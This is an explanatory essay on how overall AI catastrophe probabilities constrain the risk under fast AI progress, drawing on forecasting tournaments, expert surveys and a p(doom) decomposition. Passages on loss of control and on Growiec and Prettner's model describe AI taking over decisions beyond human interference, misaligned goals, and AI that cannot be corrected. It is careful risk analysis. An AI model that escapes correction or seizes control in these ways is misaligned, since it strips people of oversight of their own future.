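# How much fast AI progress a one percent catastrophe estimate allows

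## What a one percent estimate says, and who gives one

Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe range from a small fraction of one percent to near certainty, and some careful forecasters land close to 1%. Such an estimate averages over very different futures. AI progress may slow down or stay manageable. Or rapid scaling may continue, with developers training larger systems on more computing power, until AI matches or surpasses the best humans at most tasks. Someone who puts the overall risk at 1% and gives even odds to continued rapid scaling must therefore put the risk at no more than 2% if that scaling continues.

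Futures with continued scaling get half of the total probability, so half of their risk counts toward the overall figure. If their risk were 10%, they would add five percentage points, and the overall figure could not be 1%. Their risk can be at most 2%, and only if the other futures carry no risk. If the other futures carry a risk of 0.5%, the maximum for continued scaling drops to 1.5%.

Two percent may be right, but it is a bolder claim than the 1% it comes from, and a person can accept the 1% without noticing the 2%. Naming the numbers helps keep them apart. The 1% is the *overall estimate*. The *fast world* is the future in which rapid scaling continues, the *benign world* is the alternative, and the *weight* is the 50% probability of the fast world. The 2% is the *conditional risk*, the chance of catastrophe in the fast world, and the half percent is the *residual risk*, the chance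 in the benign world.

### Degrees of belief

The 1% is a degree of belief, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. The forecaster is as confident of the event as of drawing the one black ball from a bag of a hundred. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the danger at 10% to 20% and told CNN that anyone who offers such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". That may well describe where the numbers come from, but if one person makes several such guesses, we can still check whether they are consistent with each other.

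A conditional probability is how likely someone thinks one thing is, assuming another is true. The assumption need not be likely, so someone who thinks fast AI progress is very improbable can still hold a view about how it would go.

The rule of total probability connects these. To get the overall risk, one multiplies the risk in each case by the chance of that case and adds the results. The cases must not overlap, and together they must cover everything that could happen. For example, suppose a cyclist expects rain on 20 of her next 100 working mornings. She arrives late half the time in the rain and one time in twenty on dry mornings. She should expect ten late arrivals in the rain and four in the dry, so her overall chance of being late is 14%.

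The puzzle about AI comes from running this calculation backwards. Suppose the cyclist says she will be late on only 2 mornings in 100, but still expects 20 wet ones. Even if both late arrivals fall on wet mornings, that is 2 out of 20, so rain can make her late at most one time in ten. If she also insists that rain usually makes her late, at least one of her numbers has to change, but she can't work out which from the arithmetic alone.

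### The 2022 tournament

Some of the best-documented estimates near 1% come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 experts on AI and other large-scale dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants worked in teams to refine their own forecasts and the written reasons for them.

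It is hard to reward accuracy on a question that runs to 2100, especially when one possible outcome is human extinction. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored better the closer those predictions were to the others' actual forecasts. The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments.

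These were the median forecasts for AI, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The same superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, nearly twice their figure for AI. These forecasts all date from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, but a newer expert panel gave figures of similar magnitude in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

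Two estimates in the table are close to 1%, but they come from different groups and concern different events. Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 0.73%, and AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 1.1%. A claim that forecasters put the risk at roughly 1% could refer to either. The AI experts' estimates were about seven times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and nearly forty times for extinction.

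*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's view despite months of argument. It suggests that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, since no result was due soon that could embarrass them. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most, complained that the organisers had spread the persuasion over 59 questions. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few core disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might pass from human to superhuman levels. His complaint appears in *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the results. Many superforecasters, by this account, saw recent AI progress as another round of hype.

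McCluskey also guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact was about how powerful AI would become this century. That is one participant's impression, but if it is right, much of the superforecasters' optimism came from giving fast AI progress a low probability, and their estimate of the risk if progress is fast could be well above their overall 2.13%. The organisers read the evidence somewhat differently. They thought an expected slowdown in technical progress was not the main source of the superforecasters' doubts.

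Reciprocal scores, which measure skill at predicting other forecasters, offer a possible reason to prefer the lower numbers. The fifth of superforecasters with the best scores gave a median of 1.82% for catastrophe by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 3%. If this skill goes along with skill at predicting the world, those answers deserve extra weight. Hadshar points out a less flattering explanation for the superforecasters' advantage. It came from predicting one another, and they are a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

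### Which event, and by when

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. According to Astral Codex Ten, probably no event in recorded history meets this definition, since the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people but took decades. Extinction meant a human population below 5,000, so a disaster could kill billions without counting as extinction if enough people survived in bunkers or on remote islands. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 is about a sixth of their median for catastrophe, and the AI experts' is a quarter of theirs.

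Permanent loss of human control is a separate event, in which people can no longer decide their own future, for instance because they cannot correct or switch off the AI systems that run their affairs. Everyone could survive and live in comfort, in which case the loss of control would not count under either of the tournament's questions. So a person can put extinction at 1% and permanent loss of control at 20% without contradiction. In the 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2120. He defined that as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which is broad enough to include a lasting loss of control. Hadshar warns against comparing Ord's 10% directly with the superforecasters' 0.38%, because Ord's event is broader and the date is later.

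Estimates are much higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. On the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), "catastrophic" there meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The tournament's threshold was roughly 800 million deaths, so these higher estimates don't necessarily contradict its results.

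The date, or *horizon*, matters as much as the event. The chance that something happens by a given date cannot fall as the date moves later, and the superforecasters' estimate for catastrophe is more than two hundred times as high for 2100 as for 2030. By their standards, a one percent forecast would be alarming for 2030, at a hundred times their median, but reassuring for 2100.

In the sum over the fast and benign worlds, the overall estimate, the conditional risk and the residual risk must all refer to the same event and the same horizon. The weight, which is the probability of fast progress, can have a different date. One can ask how likely fast progress is by 2030, and then how likely a catastrophe is by 2100 with and without it. But the alternative to fast progress by 2030 includes futures in which it arrives in 2035, so one can no longer assume that the residual risk is small.

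### Estimates of ten percent and more

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is more than 10% (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). He considers the risk from existing models low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*), so his figure concerns systems that nobody has built yet, and it already includes some judgement about how likely such systems are to be built. If nearly all of the risk comes from fast AI progress, someone who shares Hubinger's overall estimate and gives fast progress even odds would have to put the risk under fast progress above 20%.

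Hubinger's estimate is more than three hundred times the tournament superforecasters' median for extinction by 2050, and more than nine times the AI experts'. Differences in definition can't explain the gap, because they should make Hubinger's number smaller. Hubinger's event is slightly narrower than the tournament's extinction, which allows for a few thousand survivors, and the decade ends in 2036 rather than 2050. The four years of AI progress between the two forecasts might explain some of the gap.

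Scribner reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, with no date. The upper end is about double the AI experts' 12% for catastrophe by 2100. But people who give a "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for such estimates, sometimes mean extinction and sometimes the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Without knowing which outcome Amodei means and by when, we can't tell whether his estimate conflicts with the experts' 12%, or even with a 1% estimate for something narrower.

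### Coherent is not the same as accurate

Probabilities are *coherent* if together they obey the rules of probability. Suppose two people both give the fast world even odds and treat the residual risk as negligible. One has a conditional risk of 2% and an overall estimate of 1%, and the other has 40% and 20%. Both are coherent, but at least one is badly wrong about the danger. A third person who combines even odds and a conditional risk of 10% with an overall estimate of 1% is incoherent, even though that 10% could be the most accurate number any of the three has given.

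Anyone can check an estimate's coherence today, but checking its accuracy has to wait for events. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists slow feedback among the main difficulties of forecasting in this area. Even a long wait may settle little. Astral Codex Ten remarks that humanity's survival to 2100 would hardly show whether 3% or 0.4% was the better estimate of extinction risk. The higher estimate implies a 97% chance of survival, and the lower one implies 99.6%.

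The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 forecasting questions to come due. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then, and experts had given 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

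These misses are a reason to doubt the superforecasters' judgment of how fast AI will progress, and so to doubt any low probability they give to fast progress. They are much less direct evidence about how dangerous fast progress would be. Across all the resolved questions, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views of the long-run risks. So far, the track record gives little reason to trust the people who say 1% over the people who say 10%, or vice versa.

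## How the weight on fast progress and the risk within it trade off

Two forecasters who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1% may agree on little else. One may think the fast world improbable but very dangerous, while the other expects it and thinks people will handle it well. A short formula shows which combinations of beliefs fit the same overall estimate. Let p be the overall estimate, w the weight on the fast world, r the conditional risk and b the residual risk. The benign world gets the rest of the probability, 1 − w, so the rule of total probability gives

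p = w × r + (1 − w) × b

Suppose a forecaster gives the fast world a weight of 10% and a conditional risk of 5.5%, and gives the benign world a residual risk of 0.5%. The fast world then adds 0.55 percentage points to the overall estimate and the benign world adds 0.45, for a total of 1%. If the forecaster is undecided between views of how dangerous the fast world is, the conditional risk r is the average of the risk estimates from those views, weighted by how much the forecaster believes each.

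### Solving for the missing number

Three of these numbers are normally enough to work out the fourth. To find the conditional risk, subtract the benign world's contribution from the overall estimate and divide what remains by the weight:

r = (p − (1 − w) × b) / w

The weight takes one more step, because it appears twice in the formula. Multiplying out the brackets gives p = w × r + b − w × b. Moving b to the left and collecting the terms that contain w gives p − b = w × (r − b), and so

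w = (p − b) / (r − b)

The *implied weight* is the only weight on fast progress at which a forecaster's other three numbers are consistent. Someone who estimates the risk of catastrophe at 1% overall, 8% in the fast world and 0.5% in the benign world has an implied weight of (1 − 0.5)/(8 − 0.5), or about 7%. If they thought the two worlds equally likely and kept the same risk for each, their overall estimate would be 4.25%.

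The overall estimate is a weighted average of r and b, so no weight works unless the estimate lies between them. For example, if someone puts the overall risk at 1%, but the risk at 6% in the fast world and 1.5% in the benign world, the formula gives an impossible weight of minus 11%, because both worlds are more dangerous than their supposed average. If both risks are below the overall estimate, the formula gives a weight above 100%, which is also impossible. If r and b are equal, speed makes no difference to the risk, so the overall estimate must equal them both and any weight fits.

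The formula for r can also give impossible answers. With a weight of 0.5% and no residual risk, an overall estimate of 1% would need a conditional risk of 200%. Even certain catastrophe in the fast world would add only half a percentage point, so the other half point would have to come from the benign world. With even odds and a residual risk of 3%, r is negative because the benign world alone adds 1.5 points, more than the entire 1% estimate.

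### The allowance at one percent

For an overall estimate of 1%, these are the conditional risks that go with different weights:

| Weight on the fast world | Conditional risk if the residual risk is 0 | Conditional risk if the residual risk is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 5.5% |
| 25% | 4% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 1.25% | 1.125% |

With no residual risk, the conditional risk r is 1% divided by the weight w, so doubling w halves r. Each halving removes fewer percentage points than the last, so a graph of r against w falls steeply at low weights and then flattens out. Raising the weight from 5% to 6% lowers r from 20% to 16.7%, but raising it from 50% to 51% lowers r by only about 0.04 percentage points.

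When the weight on fast progress is small, we can infer little from the overall estimate about how dangerous a forecaster thinks fast progress would be. With no residual risk, a forecaster who can't say whether fast progress has a 5% or a 10% chance could put the conditional risk anywhere from 10% to 20%. The exact weight hardly matters once it is large, since moving it from 60% to 80% lowers the conditional risk only from about 1.7% to 1.25%.

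The effect of the residual risk is easier to see after rearranging the formula once more:

r = b + (p − b) / w

The residual risk b applies in every world, fast or benign, so only the rest of the overall estimate, p − b, can make the fast world more dangerous than the benign one. A residual risk of 0.5% uses up half of a 1% estimate. If b is 0.9%, a tenth of the estimate is left, and even a forecaster who gives the fast world a weight of only 5% can put its risk no higher than 2.9%. If b is 1%, nothing is left, and the fast world has to be exactly as safe as the benign one.

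The half-percent residual risk in the benign world matters most for people who doubt that fast progress will happen, because it applies to nearly all of their probability. With 95% on the benign world, it adds 0.475 points, almost half of the 1% total. Rounding it down to zero would suggest that r can be 20%, when the right answer is 10.5%. With 80% on fast progress, the same rounding makes little difference, giving 1.25% instead of 1.125%.

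### Three forecasters who agree on the total

Imagine three forecasters who all put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 1% and the residual risk at 0.5%.

The doubter gives the fast world a weight of 5%, and the reason might be that scaling will not be enough without new breakthroughs. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that some participants in the 2022 tournament (XPT) made this argument. The doubter puts the risk of catastrophe in the fast world at 10.5%. The fast world therefore adds 0.525 percentage points to the total and the benign world adds 0.475, so nearly half of the doubter's estimated risk comes from futures in which AI never gets very far.

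The truster gives the fast world a weight of 80% and a conditional risk of 1.125%, so the fast world contributes 0.9 percentage points, nearly all of the total. The truster has to believe that fast progress ends in catastrophe only about one time in ninety. People who defend numbers like this often list several things that would all have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen.

A third forecaster is in between, and gives the fast world a 25% weight and a 2.5% risk of catastrophe. The fast world then adds 0.625 percentage points to the total risk, and the benign world adds 0.375.

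All three views are coherent and give the same 1% total. If the doubter and the truster compared only their totals, they would think they agreed, even though the doubter considers the fast world more than nine times as dangerous as the truster does.

### How far each belief moves the estimate

The differences show up when one of the inputs changes. In calculus terms, the sensitivities are

dp/dw = r − b and dp/dr = w

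Moving one percentage point of probability from the benign world to the fast one changes the overall estimate by one hundredth of the difference between their risks. If the risk within the fast world rises by one point instead, the overall estimate rises in proportion to that world's weight. The table applies two changes to each forecaster's numbers, one at a time.

| Forecaster | Weight | Conditional risk | Overall estimate if the weight rises by 10 points | Overall estimate if the conditional risk rises by 5 points |
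|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubter | 5% | 10.5% | 2% | 1.25% |
| In between | 25% | 2.5% | 1.2% | 2.25% |
| Truster | 80% | 1.125% | 1.06% | 5% |

The doubter's estimate doubles when the weight on fast progress rises from 5% to 15%, while the truster's hardly changes when the weight rises from 80% to 90%. The truster's estimate is far more sensitive to being wrong about safety. If the risk given fast progress turns out to be 6.125%, the truster's estimate rises from 1% to 5%.

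That comparison is a little unfair to the truster, because adding five points raises the doubter's conditional risk by about half but multiplies the truster's by more than five. If each forecaster's conditional risk merely doubles, the doubter's overall estimate rises to 1.525% and the truster's to 1.9%. The truster is still more exposed, though by less than the table suggests. Adding points is more useful if one expects errors in r to be a matter of percentage points, and doubling is more useful if one expects them to be a matter of multiples. Multiples seem more natural for very small probabilities, since an estimate of 1.125% can't be five points too high.

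The doubter and the truster should therefore look for different evidence. News that AI is progressing faster than expected should worry the doubter, while the truster has mostly accounted for it already. A serious failure to control an advanced AI system should worry the truster a great deal. It would worry the doubter too, but less, because the doubter gives only a 5% chance to fast progress, where such a failure matters most.

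When the weight on fast progress and the conditional risk both rise, adding their separate effects gives too low a total. If the doubter raises the weight by ten points and the conditional risk by five, the separate effects are 1 point and 0.25 points, which would bring the total from 1% to 2.25%. The correct total is 2.75%, because the five extra points of risk also apply to the ten extra points of weight, adding another 0.5 points. Evidence that AI is both faster and harder to control than expected can therefore raise a low estimate by more than the sum of the two separate effects.

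### When there is a middle world

Two worlds are often too few. AI progress could be too fast to count as slow and still fall well short of matching the best humans. With slow, moderate and rapid progress as separate cases, the formula becomes

p = w(slow) × r(slow) + w(moderate) × r(moderate) + w(rapid) × r(rapid)

The three weights must add up to 100%, and the overall estimate must lie between the lowest and the highest of the three risks. This example again gives a total of 1%:

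| World | Weight | Risk | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40% | 0.1% | 0.04 points |
| Moderate | 50% | 1.2% | 0.60 points |
| Rapid | 10% | 3.6% | 0.36 points |

The moderate world is only a third as dangerous as the rapid one, but it is five times as likely, and it accounts for most of the risk. Suppose the forecaster publishes the overall estimate, the weight on the rapid world, and the risks under slow and rapid progress, but nothing about moderate progress. A reader who assumes that everything except the rapid world is slow will calculate 90% × 0.1% + 10% × 3.6%, or 0.45%. That is less than half of the forecaster's 1%, so the reader will wrongly think the numbers are inconsistent. Working backwards from 1% under the same assumption, the reader would conclude that the forecaster really puts the risk under rapid progress at 9.1% instead of 3.6%.

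The benign world here includes both slow and moderate progress, so the residual risk, b, is the average of their risks, weighted by their probabilities. That average is 0.64/0.9, or about 0.71%. Using the slow world's risk alone would understate b by a factor of about seven.

Counting moderate progress as part of the fast world would raise the weight from 10% to 60% and lower the conditional risk from 3.6% to 1.6%, without any change in the forecaster's beliefs. So a weight and a conditional risk from different sources belong in the same formula only if both sources define fast progress the same way.

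In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, with AI only a capable assistant to human workers, and a 10% chance if progress is rapid. The institute's summary has no figure for moderate progress. If that risk is between 2% and 10%, a 50% chance of moderate progress could add between one and five percentage points to someone's overall estimate of catastrophe.

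### Working backwards from 0.38%

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) show how someone could arrive at 0.38%, the tournament superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100. They took the figure from a list of estimates compiled by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development, and found four probabilities that reproduce it.

Their calculation begins with the arrival of transformative AI, which they define as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. They call the probability that it arrives by a chosen date p₁. If it does arrive, p₂ is the probability that it takes over the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere. After a takeover, p₃ is the probability of misalignment, meaning that the AI's goals conflict with the long-run flourishing of humanity. The remaining danger is that the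 AI starts out well aligned but is not corrigible, so that it can't correct its goals when circumstances change. Growiec and Prettner give the example of pollution whose dangers become apparent only over time. The probability of this lack of corrigibility is p₄. Doom can come from misalignment at the start or from a failure to correct course later, so

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

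Under the label "Nothing Ever Changes", Growiec and Prettner get the superforecasters' number by setting p₁ to 20% and the other three probabilities to 10% each. The chance of a takeover is then 20% × 10%, or 2%. A tenth of that, 0.2%, is takeover by a misaligned AI. In the other 1.8%, the AI starts out aligned, but a tenth of those cases, 0.18%, end badly. These add up to 0.38%.

In the terms used above, transformative AI has a weight of 20% and a conditional risk of 1.9%, for a total of 0.38%. If the fast world were instead defined as one where AI takes over, the weight would be 2% and the conditional risk 19%, with the same total. The residual risk is zero either way, because Growiec and Prettner assume that AI poses no existential risk unless it takes over. They acknowledge that this leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse. The omission matters more for a low estimate than for a high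 one. If the 80% of futures without transformative AI carried a risk of 0.1%, they would add 0.08 points, about a fifth of the 0.38%.

The reconstruction shows that several fairly unlikely steps in a row are enough to produce a very low estimate, without near certainty about any one of them. Someone who holds such an estimate need not believe that transformative AI is impossible or that alignment is bound to succeed.

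Growiec and Prettner present these four numbers as illustrations, warn against attributing them to superforecasters, and know of no expert estimates of the four probabilities. Infinitely many other combinations give the same total. If p₃ and p₄ stay at 10%, any values of p₁ and p₂ that multiply to 2% give 0.38%. A forecaster could give transformative AI a 4% chance and takeover a 50% chance if it arrives, which makes the conditional risk 9.5%. Another could choose 80% and 2.5%, which makes the conditional risk 0.475%. These conditional risks differ by a factor of twenty, but both forecasters get a total of 0.38%. Growiec and Prettner make the same point about higher estimates, since different inputs can also lead to a total of about 20%.

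The superforecasters' answers about when advanced AI will arrive depend heavily on how it is defined, so they don't settle how much weight to put on fast progress. Hadshar reports a median of about 75% that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. For 2070, the medians are about 13% for AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly, and about 3.8% for AI that brings a year of more than 15% growth in world output. If these were used as the weight, with no residual risk, the conditional risk would be about 0.5%, 3% and 10% respectively. Growiec and Prettner's weight of 20% falls between 3.8% and 75%, but that range is too wide to confirm it.

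The estimates also cover different events, since Growiec and Prettner count permanent human disempowerment as doom, while the superforecasters' 0.38% covers only extinction. Many tournament participants doubted extinction because they thought it would be extremely hard to kill people in remote places, and the four-step calculation has no step for that doubt. A superforecaster who thinks one in ten cases of doom would mean extinction could put the chance of doom at 3.8% and still answer 0.38%.

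The 10% chance of takeover is especially hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Growiec and Prettner expect some form of takeover once transformative AI exists, since competition would push people and firms to hand over decisions that humans make too slowly. Growiec also describes AI on a personal website as "a source of existential risk for humanity". If p₂ is 90% instead of 10% and the other three values stay the same, the total rises from 0.38% to 3.42%. A reader who accepts their economic argument would have to either give up the low total or change the other values.

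Back-solving is more useful for setting limits than for discovering beliefs. If a forecaster estimates the overall risk at 0.38% and the chance of transformative AI at 50%, the risk after its arrival can be at most 0.76% for the same event and horizon, however the forecaster divides that risk between takeover, misalignment and later failures. We would have to ask the forecaster to learn whether 50% is their actual estimate.

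## How likely forecasters think fast progress is

Since 2025, researchers have asked several hundred experts and superforecasters how likely fast AI progress is. Typical answers for rapid progress by 2030 range from 10% to 23%, but they depend on how the researchers defined "rapid".

### What continues when scaling continues

Someone who expects scaling to continue may only mean that developers will keep adding computing power. The median expert expects the resources for this to grow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports median forecasts that AI will use 7% of US electricity by 2030, about seven times its share in 2024, and that private investment in AI will double to $260 billion a year.

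More computing power does not necessarily make AI much better, though. A more demanding meaning of fast progress is that AI systems keep gaining abilities until they match the best humans. Scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems, are an imperfect guide to that. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people who think human-level AI is far off may still expect benchmark scores to climb quickly, while doubting that high scores bring human-level AI much closer.

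Many economists doubt that highly capable AI would necessarily transform society. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to assume that AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Under that assumption, the median forecast for US economic growth in the late 2040s was 3.5% a year, only one percentage point higher than without it. The US economy grew at similar rates after the Second World War.

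One forecaster can give each of these meanings a different weight. Imagine someone who puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 1% and the chance that computing power keeps growing at 80%. They give a 30% chance that computing power grows and AI comes to match the best humans, and a 10% chance that all this happens and AI transforms society as well. They put the risk at 6% if society is transformed, at 1% if AI matches the best humans without transforming society, at 0.3% if only computing power grows, and at 0.25% if even that stops. These beliefs give three different pairs of weight and conditional risk:

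| What counts as the fast world | Weight | Conditional risk | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power keeps growing | 80% | 1.19% | 0.25% |
| AI also matches the best humans | 30% | 2.67% | 0.29% |
| AI also transforms society | 10% | 6% | 0.44% |

Every row gives the same total risk of 1%. Broader definitions of fast progress have a higher probability and a lower conditional risk. A critic who multiplied the 80% probability in the top row by the 6% conditional risk in the bottom row would get a 4.8% risk from fast progress alone, and would wrongly call the forecaster incoherent.

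### The scenarios for 2030

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. Its 339 experts come from computer science, industry, economics and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In the first round, Murphy and colleagues described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. The descriptions cover what AI can do, even if laws or habits prevent its use. An ability generally counts only if AI is as reliable as human professionals and costs no more than their salary for the same working time.

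| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI handles about half of those that take a person a day | AI handles almost all that take up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, few new solutions to hard problems | Quick improvements to things like solar cells, with human assistants | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
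| Novels | Need heavy rewriting | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Do so in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |
| Cars | None can drive itself everywhere | Drive themselves wherever a person could | Are also 99.9% safer than human drivers |

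The rapid scenario is the closest of the three to the fast world, but it also requires very capable robots. An AI that outclassed every scientist and programmer but could not fix a leaking pipe would fit it only in part, and many imaginable catastrophes do not require that kind of physical skill. A forecaster may therefore give the rapid scenario a lower probability than AI that is capable enough to be dangerous.

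The average expert's answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

### What the 23% measures

Murphy and colleagues at first reported these figures as the chances of each scenario, but they had asked the panel to predict what share of LEAP panellists, at the end of 2030, would pick each scenario as the best match for the state of AI. Some readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, an analyst who predicts that a candidate will get 54% of the vote may well give that candidate a 90% chance of winning.

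A little algebra shows how far apart the two can be. Let q be the probability of rapid progress. Let v be the share of the panel that would vote for "rapid" if it happened, and u the share that would do so if it didn't. The vote share to expect, on average, is

s = q × v + (1 − q) × u

and therefore

q = (s − u) / (v − u)

Three panellists could all answer 23% and still give rapid progress different probabilities. If one expects the panel to judge well, with 90% voting "rapid" if progress is rapid and 5% if it isn't, that panellist's probability of rapid progress is about 21%. If a second expects a less accurate vote, with 80% and 20%, the probability is 5%. If the third expects 75% and 0%, it is about 31%.

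Even this assumes that people worked out the average. A panellist who thought rapid progress unlikely might have given the vote share they considered most likely, which for the first of these three would be 5%. Others probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had done so because he misread the question. The 23% is probably an average of answers to several different questions.

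The institute accepted the point about wording and corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers still defended the question. They argued that a direct forecast of "rapid progress" would be impossible to score because people may disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, whereas the panel's votes can be counted. Asking about the whole panel also helps to separate one stubborn member's idea of "rapid" from the general view. They added that the report's main findings relied on many other questions.

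Those are good reasons to ask about votes, but votes still aren't probabilities. If someone's overall estimate is 1% and the residual risk is zero, using a weight of 23% in the formula limits the conditional risk to 4.3%. If their real weight is 5%, the limit is 20%.

Another complaint was that even the slow scenario includes robots that load dishwashers. With nothing slower on the list, respondents might expect more progress than they otherwise would. One of the researchers replied that "best match" covers slower futures too, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Giving a second group a list with a slower option would measure the effect.

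### Weights from later surveys

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues used similar scenarios but asked participants for the probability that an expert panel would judge each one to be the best match. This question is better because a few eccentric votes no longer matter if the panel as a whole picks the right scenario.

The participants included 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy research, and 38 superforecasters. Each spent about eight hours on the survey. The organisers checked that each person's three probabilities added up to 100% and that their forecasts for each scenario were consistent with their overall forecasts. Anyone whose answers failed a check had a chance to revise them. In February 2026 the LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the survey.

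| Group and date | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2025 (average predicted vote share) | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Economists, 2025–26 (average) | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters, 2025–26 (average) | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| LEAP experts, February 2026 (median) | 23.7% | 50.2% | 20% |
| LEAP superforecasters, February 2026 (median) | 26% | 54% | 15% |

Averages and medians are not directly comparable here because a minority of high answers pulls the averages up. The median economist gave the rapid scenario 10% in the 2025–26 survey and 20% on the LEAP panel. That difference could come from the later date or from who took part. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and had a final sample of 121, so the people who agree to spend a day on such a survey may not be typical.

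Individual economists also differed widely. A quarter of them put the probability of rapid progress at 7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more. Suppose one economist at 7% and another at 20% both put the overall risk of catastrophe at 1%, and both assume there is no risk without rapid progress. The risk if progress is rapid would then be about 14% for the first and 5% for the second.

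All of these weights refer to 2030, while most estimates of catastrophe run to 2050 or 2100. The residual risk used with these weights therefore has to include the risk from fast progress after 2030, and could easily exceed half a percent.

### Artificial general intelligence by 2050 and 2100

For the later dates, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the LEAP panel's eighth round, held in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile worker on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the human labour.

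The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065.

These dates assume that AGI arrives at some point this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives a probability of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so AGI only becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

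Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and puts the risk of catastrophe by then at 1%, can put the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives at 2.5% at most, even assuming there is no risk without AGI. For 2100, with an 80% chance of AGI, the limit is 1.25%. The 2050 limit is less strict than it looks because a low conditional risk can partly reflect a late arrival. AGI that arrives in 2048, for example, has only two years to cause a catastrophe by 2050.

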